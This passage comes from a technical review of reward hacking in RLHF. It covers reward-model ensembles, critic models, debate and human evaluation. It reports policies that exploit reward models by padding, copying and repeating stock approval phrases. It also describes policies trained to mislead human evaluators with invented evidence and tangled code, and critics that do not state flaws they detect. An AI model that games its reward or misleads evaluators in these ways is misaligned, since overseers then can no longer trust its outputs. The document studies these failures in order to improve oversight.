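The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. At the largest size, they ranked 71.4% of pairs of Reddit summaries correctly on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But they differed more under optimization. When two reward models with different pretraining each selected the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time. The selected outputs also received higher scores from reward models that shared the selecting model's pretraining than from those that didn't, at every model size.

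This is probably because pretraining largely determines which features of a text a reward model can detect. Fine-tuning on preference data sets how much each feature counts toward the score, but changes the features only modestly. Five reward models that start from the same features therefore tend to score an unfamiliar output wrongly in the same way. Using a different pretraining seed changes the features, and therefore some of the errors.

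This extra diversity improved the results. The researchers used a larger reward model to compare outputs selected by best-of-n with those of the starting policy. On Reddit summaries, the selected outputs won 85.3% of the time with an average single reward model, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble and 90% with a pretrain ensemble. Pretrain ensembles also had the advantage on summaries when the judge was PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen the preference data. On assistant answers judged by PaLM 2, both kinds of ensemble did better than single reward models but did not differ significantly from each other.

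Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from their starting point, and in some runs the larger reward model's scores fell while the training reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models, in many cases with finetune ensembles, and least often with pretrain ensembles, where it occurred only with the smallest members. PaLM 2 detected more exploitation than the larger reward model, which was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. The training schedule may also help explain why these results are worse than those of Coste and colleagues. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence at several strengths of KL penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues measured policies during training, so a policy at a given KL might not yet have found the highest-scoring outputs possible at that KL.

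The two studies also disagree about how to combine scores. In *Helping or Herding?*, the mean usually performed best or close to it, and the minimum generally performed worse than the alternatives. The cautious rules did slightly better only when smaller reward models scored Reddit summaries. This result fits the theory if smaller models' errors differ more from one another.

### Exploits that every member rewarded

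Eisenstein and colleagues also examined what their policies had learned to write. They found five habits that training against a pretrain ensemble did not prevent:

| Task | Habit | Change during training |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant answers | Writing in list format | To about 50% of answers, against about 8% in the preference data |
| Reddit summaries | Writing at greater length | Length doubled |
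| Reddit summaries | Copying from the post | Longest sequence of characters in common with the post doubled |
| Factually accurate news summaries | Writing very little | Length fell rapidly |
| Factually accurate news summaries | Leaving out numbers | Share of summaries with numbers fell rapidly |

The last two make sense because a short summary without numbers contains little that could be false. Ensembles helped only slightly on this task, and using reward models with different pretraining added almost nothing. The researchers suspect the strategy is so simple that every reward model gives it a high score.

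Shared preference data explains some of the other habits. Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, so any reward model trained on their choices would tend to score both higher, whatever its pretraining. The data does not obviously explain the lists, which were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, but policies trained against three of the five members, and against the ensemble, still learned to produce them.

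An invented example shows how a slight preference becomes an exploit. Suppose true quality does not depend on length, but five reward models have learned to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each standard deviation of extra length. The disagreement penalty is half the variance of their scores.

| Extra length (standard deviations) | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
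| 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 4.0 to 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.75 |
| 10 | 8.0 to 12.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 9.00 |

The members disagree more as the text gets longer, but their average score rises faster than the penalty. All three rules therefore reward a policy for padding its summaries, and the penalized score does not peak until 50 standard deviations. Eisenstein and colleagues explain their results similarly. Ensembles are useful for flagging cases near the boundary between good and bad, but they underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

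### Disagreement as a guide to error

A disagreement penalty works only if the ensemble members disagree where they are wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022) had already measured how often they do in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They trained one reward model on a large set of human comparisons of summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions, and checked whether the members disagreed most on the pairs that the ensemble got most wrong.

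The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and 0.36 with 42, so even the largest ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. This made disagreement a poor guide to which predictions were wrong. The ensemble's average confidence, however, was well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time.

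Gleave and Irving also used disagreement between ensemble members to choose which comparisons to label. After 4,096 labels, the resulting reward models were no more accurate than those trained on randomly selected comparisons. The same approach had often worked in simulated robotics and Atari games, where researchers trained the reward models from scratch. Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained language model. *Helping or Herding?* later supported this hypothesis.

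Their measurements cover ordinary pairs of summaries rather than outputs from a policy under optimization, so they do not contradict the benefit that Coste and colleagues found. Penalizing disagreement can block an output that one member greatly overrates, even if disagreement is a weak signal on typical outputs.

### Cheaper ensembles

Five full reward models need roughly five times the memory and computation of one, both to train and to score each output. Several groups have tried to get the benefit of an ensemble with less of both, mostly by letting the members share parts of the network. The table gives approximate sizes for three members built on a 7-billion-parameter model, assuming that the adapters add about 1% in total.

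| Variant | Parameters in memory while the policy trains | What the members cannot vary |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models | 21 billion | Nothing, if each has its own pretraining |
| Shared backbone | Just over 7 billion | Everything except the final scoring layer |
| LoRA members | About 7.1 billion | The underlying model, apart from small adjustments |
| Averaged weights | 7 billion | Pretraining, and there are no separate scores to compare |

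In a shared-backbone ensemble, each member is a final layer that turns the common network's output into a score. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three such layers with three full 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, using a 6.7-billion-parameter gold evaluator. Under PPO, both ensembles reached similar gold scores and avoided the decline seen with a single reward model. The shared version needed only one pass through the training data, while each full model needed three. The similar scores suggest that the full models, which had similar starting points, added little diversity of their own.

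LoRA (low-rank adaptation) gives each member slightly more freedom. It freezes a weight matrix W and learns an adjustment BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 adjustment requires training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested three-member ensembles with a 7-billion-parameter policy. In best-of-n, LoRA members did as well as separate reward models. In PPO, separate models exceeded the researchers' computing budget. LoRA members did better than a shared backbone in PPO, but on one of the two benchmarks the difference (4.35 against 4.20) was only about as large as the margin of error. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement gave about the same results as using the mean.

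The saving can make disagreement between ensemble members less useful for detecting over-optimization. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that disagreement among five ordinary LoRA members rose quickly early in training and then hardly distinguished good outputs from those of over-optimized policies. To make the members differ, they stacked the members' A matrices and rewarded a high nuclear norm (the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values). The norm is low when all members are copies of each other, because the stack then contains no more independent directions than a single member. With this addition, disagreement rose steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point.

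On a summarization task, a policy trained on the mean score of the diversified members still eventually lost quality, and only the disagreement penalty stopped the decline. As in the experiment of Coste and colleagues, the gold evaluator had supplied the preference labels, so the members had no shared human bias to learn. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty can discourage good but unusual outputs.

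Weight averaging saves the most computation. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models and averages their weights into a single network, which takes no more computation to run than one reward model. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay compatible, so averaging their weights usually produces a working network. Networks with different pretraining may store the same feature in different places, so averaging would mix unrelated weights. The method therefore rules out diversity in pretraining, the kind that helped most in *Helping or Herding?*. It also produces only one score per output, so the developer cannot take a minimum or penalize disagreement.

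### Peak quality, delay and later decline

An ensemble's higher final score could reflect a higher peak or a smaller decline afterwards. The large gains reported by Coste and colleagues are differences in final scores, so they include whatever was lost by the end of the search when optimizing against a single reward model. The best-of-n comparisons in *Helping or Herding?* stop at 64 candidates, a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats, so they are better evidence of a gain before any severe decline. That gain was moderate, at about five percentage points for the best ensemble.

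Whether ensembles only delay decline is harder to establish, because every run is finite. Ensembles with a small KL penalty prevented decline throughout runs of 3,000 PPO steps, and throughout runs of 6,000 steps with the largest reward models, where the policy changed more slowly.

Ensembles now often serve as a baseline for newer methods. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) built a reward model with eight parallel experts in certain layers, trained it on preferences and then merged the experts into a network of ordinary size. It compared this model with weight averaging and with ensembles of four 1.1-billion-parameter reward models, combined by mean, minimum or disagreement penalty. During PPO, policies trained against the merged model generally reached higher gold scores than those trained against any of these baselines, although the mean ensemble matched the weakest version of the merged model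 at some points.

The merged model did not solve the problem either. Its gold scores peaked and then declined, though they stayed well above those of a single ordinary reward model. In one comparison, the merged version trained with six experts per token reached a higher peak than its unmerged counterpart and then declined, while the unmerged model's gold score kept rising. A developer who judged the two by their peaks would pick the one that later got worse. The study's gold evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, and PaLM 2's verdicts in *Helping or Herding?* suggest that this overlap can hide some exploitation.

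Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found weaker results for ensembles. Their method, SignCert-PO, uses one reward model. It calculates how much that model's final layer would have to change to move each output's score across the group's average, and gives less weight in training to outputs that a small change would move. They compared it with an ensemble of three smaller reward models with a disagreement penalty. The figures show how often a gold evaluator preferred the trained policy's output to a human-written one.

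| Task and policy | Before training | Single reward model | Ensemble of three | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
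| General instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

On general instructions, training against a single reward model made the policy worse than it was at the start, while training against the ensemble left it about where it began. On summaries, training against the ensemble produced a worse policy than training against the single reward model in all four settings, and it left the smallest policy worse than it was at the start.

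The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to ensembles because Ono and colleagues used smaller members, which are less accurate, to match the ensemble's total size to the single reward model. Four of the six ensemble figures also come from a single training run. But larger members did not improve the result with the smallest policy, so member size cannot fully explain that result. SignCert-PO also collapsed when the researchers made the KL penalty very small.

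### Larger and more varied ensembles

These ensembles may have been too small, or their members too alike, to be a fair test, but the evidence on size suggests that adding members brings limited gains. Coste and colleagues found a noticeable gain from a fourth member but little from a fifth. Gleave and Irving found that going from three members to 42 raised the correlation between disagreement and error by only 0.11, and they guessed from the trend that an adequate signal might take thousands of members.

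*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) argues for larger ensembles. It proves that if a proxy is close enough to the true reward on the starting policy's outputs, the gains from optimizing the proxy carry over to true quality. It then uses this result to derive how quickly averaging helps as the ensemble grows. However, extra members help only to the extent that their errors differ.

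Larger members help in some respects. The advantage of ensembles persisted when Coste and colleagues increased the size of each reward model from 44 million to 1.3 billion parameters. However, Eisenstein and colleagues still found all five exploits with members of 770 million parameters. Most of this work used reward models that are tiny by 2026 standards, and much larger ones might share fewer crude errors, such as rewarding length. The surveys in the previous section give some reason to doubt this, since they found that the mistakes of more capable models tend to be more alike.

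The objection's point about variety is more promising, because even the pretrain ensembles shared an architecture, a corpus and a set of preferences. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested a more varied group of evaluators in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, without using the correct answers. The evaluators read each solution along with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability they gave to "Yes".

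With the policy as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. In much longer runs, accuracy then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had filled with stock phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer over and over. The researchers then averaged the rewards from four models: the policy itself and frozen Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models, which come from different developers. This smoothed the reward curve, but the average score still rose while true accuracy fell, because the policy had found templates that most of the evaluators accepted.

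This result is more telling because Rentschler and Roberts averaged the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities, so dissent lowers the reward much more than it would with an ordinary mean. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is about −1.16. A solution to which all four give 0.7 earns more, about −0.36. The policy must have found outputs that drew few firm objections from any of the four.

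This is one experiment with small evaluators on one kind of problem, and it did not test the minimum or a disagreement penalty. None of the training runs described here used either rule with large models from several developers, so the objection remains unanswered for that case. Giving each member a different criterion makes the ensemble more varied but creates another problem. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) added up separate rewards for correct answers, format and length on maths problems. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because short, neatly formatted wrong answers earned two of the three rewards.

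Rentschler and Roberts found that giving the evaluator some of the correct answers helped more than adding three evaluators. They returned to using the policy as its own evaluator and included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 10% of the training problems. Accuracy remained stable throughout the extended run. When they included the correct answer for only 1% of the problems, accuracy declined slightly but did not collapse.

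## Trials in which people evaluate with AI-written critiques

Adding evaluators does little about errors that all of them make. Critique models may do more to catch these errors, and several groups have tested whether AI-written critiques help people judge outputs.

### What training on approval does to unaided people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people without AI help judge a policy's outputs before and after training. The study used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the policy wrote a program for a hard algorithmic problem, and people had ten minutes to judge it. They could run the program and write their own tests.

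Human verdicts cost too much to use as the reward, so the researchers trained 7-billion-parameter policies against substitutes. For the reading task, they used one reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

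| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False-positive rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the increase. Carelessness cannot explain it either, because people spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

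The trained policies had learned to make errors that were harder to notice. On the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. On the programming task, they wrote tangled code that people struggled to read and therefore judged by testing. One wrong program passed every test its evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but people could easily see what was wrong with it.

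When Wen and colleagues used exact correctness as the reward, the policy's answers improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the policies learned to mislead because the reward was flawed, not because of reinforcement learning itself. The policies were small and the time limits short, so the exact rates may not hold in other settings.

### Flaws that a model can detect but doesn't state

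In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether critiques help people find flaws. They used human-written examples to train a model both to summarize one aspect of a text and to critique such summaries. Labelers then listed as many flaws as they could in a summary, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. Those with critiques found about 50% more flaws and took only a little longer.

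A longer list could mean that people had accepted bad critiques. To check this, the researchers asked some labelers to write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and to describe it. Other labelers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. The people who wrote these summaries judged 73% of the flaws listed without critiques to be valid, and 71% of those listed with critiques. Critiques therefore helped people find real flaws, although labelers still missed more than half of the hidden ones.

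The same model could also estimate the probability that a summary contained any flaw at all. This let Saunders and colleagues compare the flaws it could detect with those it would state. They generated pairs of summaries and chose the better one in two ways:

- by the model's own estimate of which summary was less likely to be flawed
- by the severity of the flaws that its critiques pointed out, as judged by people

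If the model stated every flaw it detected, the second method, which uses its critiques, should do at least as well as the first. It did worse on summaries, by about the same margin for larger and smaller models, but better on addition and reading comprehension questions.

Some of this gap may not reflect hidden knowledge of flaws. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognize the writing style of a labeler whose summaries are often poor, without having found a flaw in the particular summary. In either case, a person can act only on flaws that the critic states.

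### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

The critic of Saunders and colleagues imitated critiques written by people. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained one by reinforcement learning instead and applied it to code. They built CriticGPT from a GPT-4 model as follows:

1. Contractors take code written by ChatGPT, insert a subtle bug and describe it as if they had found it in a code review. They check that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
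2. Models write several critiques of the altered code. The contractor who inserted the bug ranks three of them together with the original description, and records whether each critique caught the bug, overlooked other serious problems or invented any.
3. A reward model learns to predict these rankings.
4. PPO trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.
5. When the critic is in use, a search procedure generates many critiques and picks one.

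Inserting the bugs gives contractors a known answer to check critiques against. On ordinary ChatGPT code, contractors often disagreed about which critique was better, and critics trained only on such code did much worse in automated tests.

The search procedure exists because longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more invented problems. Each comment in a critique begins with a quotation from the code. The search forces the critic to quote a passage, samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest and repeats this for four rounds. From the resulting 28 critiques, it picks the one with the highest value of

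reward model score + λ × number of quoted passages

where λ sets how strongly the search favours longer critiques. Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, while another has four comments and a score of 0.7. With λ = 0.1, the shorter one wins by 1.2 to 1.1. With λ = 0.2, the longer one wins by 1.5 to 1.4.

McAleese and colleagues could not say which setting produces the best training data for a policy, because collecting data and training a policy separately for each setting was too expensive.

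### People, critics and teams

The researchers then compared critiques from CriticGPT, from unaided contractors and from contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per task. On code with inserted bugs, CriticGPT caught far more bugs than unaided contractors, and raters preferred its critiques to theirs more than 80% of the time.

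Inserted bugs resemble the critic's training data, so bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself are a fairer test. On these natural bugs, the advantage was smaller:

| Comparison | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against an unaided person | 62.8% |
| Person with CriticGPT against an unaided person | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT as a critic | 62.7% |

By this measure, a person working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone, and the teams' critiques were no more comprehensive. The person did remove some of the invented problems, but the teams still reported more of these than people working alone. The sample includes only natural bugs that an earlier contractor had already noticed, so it leaves out the most worrying cases.

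Another experiment used CriticGPT to look for errors that people had missed. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that one person had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second reviewer agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

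This comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had singled out, whereas the 6% comes from a separate check without that selection. A reviewer persuaded by a false critique would also count as a success.

McAleese and colleagues ran one experiment in which they could check people's verdicts exactly, and the critiques did not help significantly. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem and had 20 minutes to say which one passed its tests, without running either. The researchers suspect the critic was at a disadvantage because they sampled many solutions to build the dataset but gave the critic only one attempt at each. A policy in training has a similar advantage over its critic, since it can make many attempts to find an output that passes review.

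OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that the company was starting to build critics like CriticGPT into its labelling process, although trainers sometimes made mistakes after reading about problems the critic had invented. CriticGPT is now mostly of historical interest, because it reviewed short pieces of code rather than the work of agents. Some later research trained critics alongside the policy, as Kenton and colleagues did in their debate training. Other studies tested whether people with AI help judge better than they would by simply accepting a model's answer.

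### Help compared with simply trusting the model

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could do better by questioning a language model than by accepting all its answers. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question a model whose direct answer was right for exactly three of the four. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the model's direct answers.

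Participants were less accurate than the model because they wrongly rejected more of its answers than they corrected. Each of the 192 people faced one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of them (37.5%) got it right. The published overall accuracy of 71% implies that participants also rejected about 100 of the model's 576 correct answers.

However, overall accuracy is an incomplete measure of an evaluator. Someone who accepts every output gives each one the same reward, so the policy learns nothing. The participants accepted about 82% of correct answers and 62.5% of wrong ones, which would give a policy a useful but weak signal.

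Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. This group scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but the study found no reliable benefit overall. On questions the model had answered wrongly, this group did clearly better. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main result.

The second study gave people web access and more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and its explanation. Half also received a list of questions GPT-4 had written, which they could research to check its answer. This group scored 73% and the other group 74%. Ten people who researched the questions without AI help scored 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 participants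 in the main study.

Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including participants who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. People who find support for one claim in an explanation may become more confident in its conclusion, even though the error lies elsewhere. Experts expected only about 40% of the suggested research questions to help. The questions told people what to check but didn't name a specific flaw, as a critique would have.

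In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who consulted a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

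These figures suggest that people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody finds an error in the model's reasoning. The advantage shrinks as models learn more of what people know. The evidence is indirect because hard questions also lead to longer conversations, and the pattern did not appear on the reading comprehension questions in the same experiment.

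### Over-reliance on the assistant

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that people checking facts relied too much on an AI assistant. When the assistant was wrong, people who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than people without help, even if they were also shown its confidence. The study used cases where the assistant was relatively unsure of its verdict.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people given an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. One alternative it describes is to collect verdicts from people and models separately and then combine them. This keeps their errors more independent, because people who see the AI's verdict first may adopt its mistakes.

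### People as judges of a debate

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers, and each can point out flaws in the other's argument. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of debate on 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic.

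Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% (38 correct answers from 92 people) to 57.6% (53 correct answers). The improvement is statistically reliable, but the final score is not clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. In a comparison condition called consultancy, one model argued for a single answer, which was wrong half of the time. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance.

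Combining people's verdicts helped more. After the debates, majority votes were right 62.5% of the time and confidence-weighted votes 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate did not reliably improve accuracy. Among people who had read a debate, judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements met that threshold. A developer could train on only these judgements, but that would mean discarding most of the labels.

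*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate worked better than consultancy, this time for claims about COVID-19. Accuracy improved by 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for sceptics, who had more false beliefs to correct.

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because trusting a consultant who is wrong half the time is no better than guessing. A model that argues for its own answer is harder to beat. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using an oversight method had done better than people who only heard a modern frontier model argue for its answer.

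Carro and colleagues' experiment allows a rough comparison of this kind because they also gave the statements directly to five commercial models. Most of these models were weaker than the debaters, and they chose correctly 85–93% of the time without reading a debate.

| Form of help | Accuracy without AI help | Accuracy with help | Accuracy from trusting a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the model | 55% | 69% | 75% |
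| Questioning it after reading both arguments | 55% | 73% | 75% |
| The model's answer and online research | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| The same, with suggested research questions | 73% | 73% | 75% |
| Reading a debate | 41% | 58% | 85–93% |

The first four rows come from Recchia and colleagues and the last from Carro and colleagues. In all of these settings, people with help were no more accurate than a model they could simply have trusted. The models had a large advantage on these knowledge questions, so the result may not apply to tasks where people know something the model doesn't. Trusting the model also doesn't protect against a policy that has learned to mislead, because its errors would no longer be the occasional, non-deceptive ones measured here.

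### Flaws that both the person and the critic miss

A worked example shows how a critic can help people a great deal in a trial and still leave a policy with something to exploit. Suppose a person working alone misses 50% of flawed outputs. A critic flags 70% of the ones the person would miss, and the person heeds 80% of those flags. The share of flawed outputs that still passes is

0.5 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.22

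so the critic reduces the false-positive rate from 50% to 22%. If the critic flagged 90% instead of 70%, the rate would fall to 14%. If the person heeded every flag, it would fall to 15%, but the person would then also accept every problem that the critic invented.

The 22% is an average, and some flaws may pass much more often than others. For example, 1,000 flawed outputs might include 900 with ordinary flaws and 100 with hidden flaws that neither the person nor the critic can see. The person alone misses 400 of the ordinary flaws and all 100 hidden ones. Of these 500 missed flaws, the critic flags 350, all ordinary, and the person heeds 280 of the flags. That leaves 120 ordinary flaws and 100 hidden ones, which is again 22% of the 1,000 outputs.

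Suppose a developer trains a policy on the assisted person's verdicts, and half of the policy's outputs are good at the start. The person accepts all of the good outputs, 13.3% of those with ordinary flaws (120 out of 900) and all of those with hidden flaws. Each round of training multiplies the frequency of each type of output by its acceptance rate, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%.

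| Training round | Good outputs | Ordinary flaws | Hidden flaws | Flawed outputs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 45% | 5% | 22% |
| 1 | 82% | 10% | 8% | 53% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 9% | 88% |
| 3 | 91% | 0.2% | 9% | 98% |

Training has improved the policy considerably, but almost all the remaining flaws are hidden. The evaluator's false-positive rate has therefore risen from 22% to 98%, even though neither the person nor the critic has become worse. Without the critic, three rounds would leave 85% good outputs, 7% with ordinary flaws and 8% with hidden ones. The critic removes ordinary flaws sooner but does not remove hidden ones.

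The outcome is much worse on tasks the policy rarely does well. If only 1% of its outputs are good at the start and a tenth of the flawed ones have hidden flaws, the same process ends with about 9% of outputs good and 91% with hidden flaws.

Invented problems also make matters worse. If false critiques lead the person to reject 10% of good outputs, outputs with hidden flaws earn more reward than good ones, and in the first example they outnumber the good ones after 22 rounds. The calculation models only changes in how often the policy produces each type of output. A real policy might also discover new hidden flaws, and a developer might notice the problem and retrain the critic.

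None of these trials trained a policy on the judgments of people who had AI help. The natural bugs in the CriticGPT experiments came from a model trained on human feedback, but that training had not selected for bugs that CriticGPT would miss. The closest approximations to such selected flaws are the bugs that contractors designed to get past a critic and the summaries that labelers wrote to mislead. People created these flaws, and they had far fewer attempts than a policy gets in training.

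McAleese and colleagues described an experiment that would settle whether critiques lead to a better policy. It would compare a policy trained on ratings by people with critiques to one trained on ratings by people without them. Lacking that comparison, they had to assume that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. They also warned that critics might consistently bias people's ratings in new ways, which a policy could then learn to exploit.

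## Training runs in which a critic argues against the policy

Kenton and colleagues ran a version of this comparison with an LLM judge in place of the person. They trained one policy on verdicts the judge gave without a critique and another on verdicts it gave after reading one. They used an exact answer checker as the gold evaluator.

### One model in two roles

A single policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, plays both solver and critic. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is the judge and stays fixed throughout. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition. Working alone, the judge solves about 67% of the validation problems. The policy starts slightly below that level and soon overtakes it, so for most of the run a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Each exchange has five steps:

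1. The solver reasons in private, then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the written solution, reasons in private, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and votes eight times, independently, on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver receives r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
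5. The learning algorithm updates the shared weights. About half of each batch trains the solver and half trains the critic.

After training, the developer keeps only the solver's answer. Kenton and colleagues therefore accept that the critic may argue against correct solutions and even lie, as long as the solver learns to answer correctly.

The solver learns from the difference between how often the judge accepts its correct answers and how often the judge accepts its wrong ones. The figures below are invented.

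| Situation | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic, early in training | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| No critic, after the solver has learned to fool the judge | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| Critic that finds real mistakes | 88% | 15% | 73 points |
| Critic whose false objections often succeed | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Critic that wins almost every time | 2% | 2% | 0 points |

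When a critic's false objections often succeed, the judge rejects most correct answers, but the solver still earns more on average by being right. Once the critic wins almost every time, right and wrong answers earn nearly the same reward, so the solver can no longer learn from it.

### Why the critic should keep learning

A fixed evaluator doesn't adapt as the policy searches for its errors, whereas a critic in training is rewarded for exposing whatever mistakes the solver currently gets past the judge. Because the critic and solver share weights, the critic also gains any mathematical skill that the solver gains. The judge only has to confirm mistakes that the critic points out, not find them itself. This is the main reason to hope that the method keeps working as models improve.

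The argument depends on the judge accepting true objections more readily than false ones. A solver and critic that share weights are also likely to overlook the same mistakes, because they have the same knowledge.

*RLAC* (2025) compared fixed and trained critics directly. Its critic names one factual claim or test case on which it expects the output to fail, and an outside checker decides whether the critic is right. If an output a must meet every criterion c, its score is

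min over c of R(a, c)

where R is 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Checking every criterion would cost too much, so the critic searches for one that the output fails. The policy tries to raise this minimum and the critic tries to lower it.

On programming problems, 42.3% of the fixed critic's test cases exposed a real bug at first, but only 33.9% did three rounds later. The trained critic stayed above 39%. The choice of critic had only a small effect on the programs. After training with the trained critic, 93.3% passed their tests, compared with 92.1% with the fixed one.

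When writing short biographies, the policy learned to get past the fixed critic by stating less. Its biographies contained an average of 17.8 correct facts, against 19.6 before training and 21.6 with the trained critic. The share of facts that were correct was slightly higher with the fixed critic (82.5% against 81.7%), so a developer who looked only at that figure would have chosen the policy that stated less.

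### What happened with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with the truth by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

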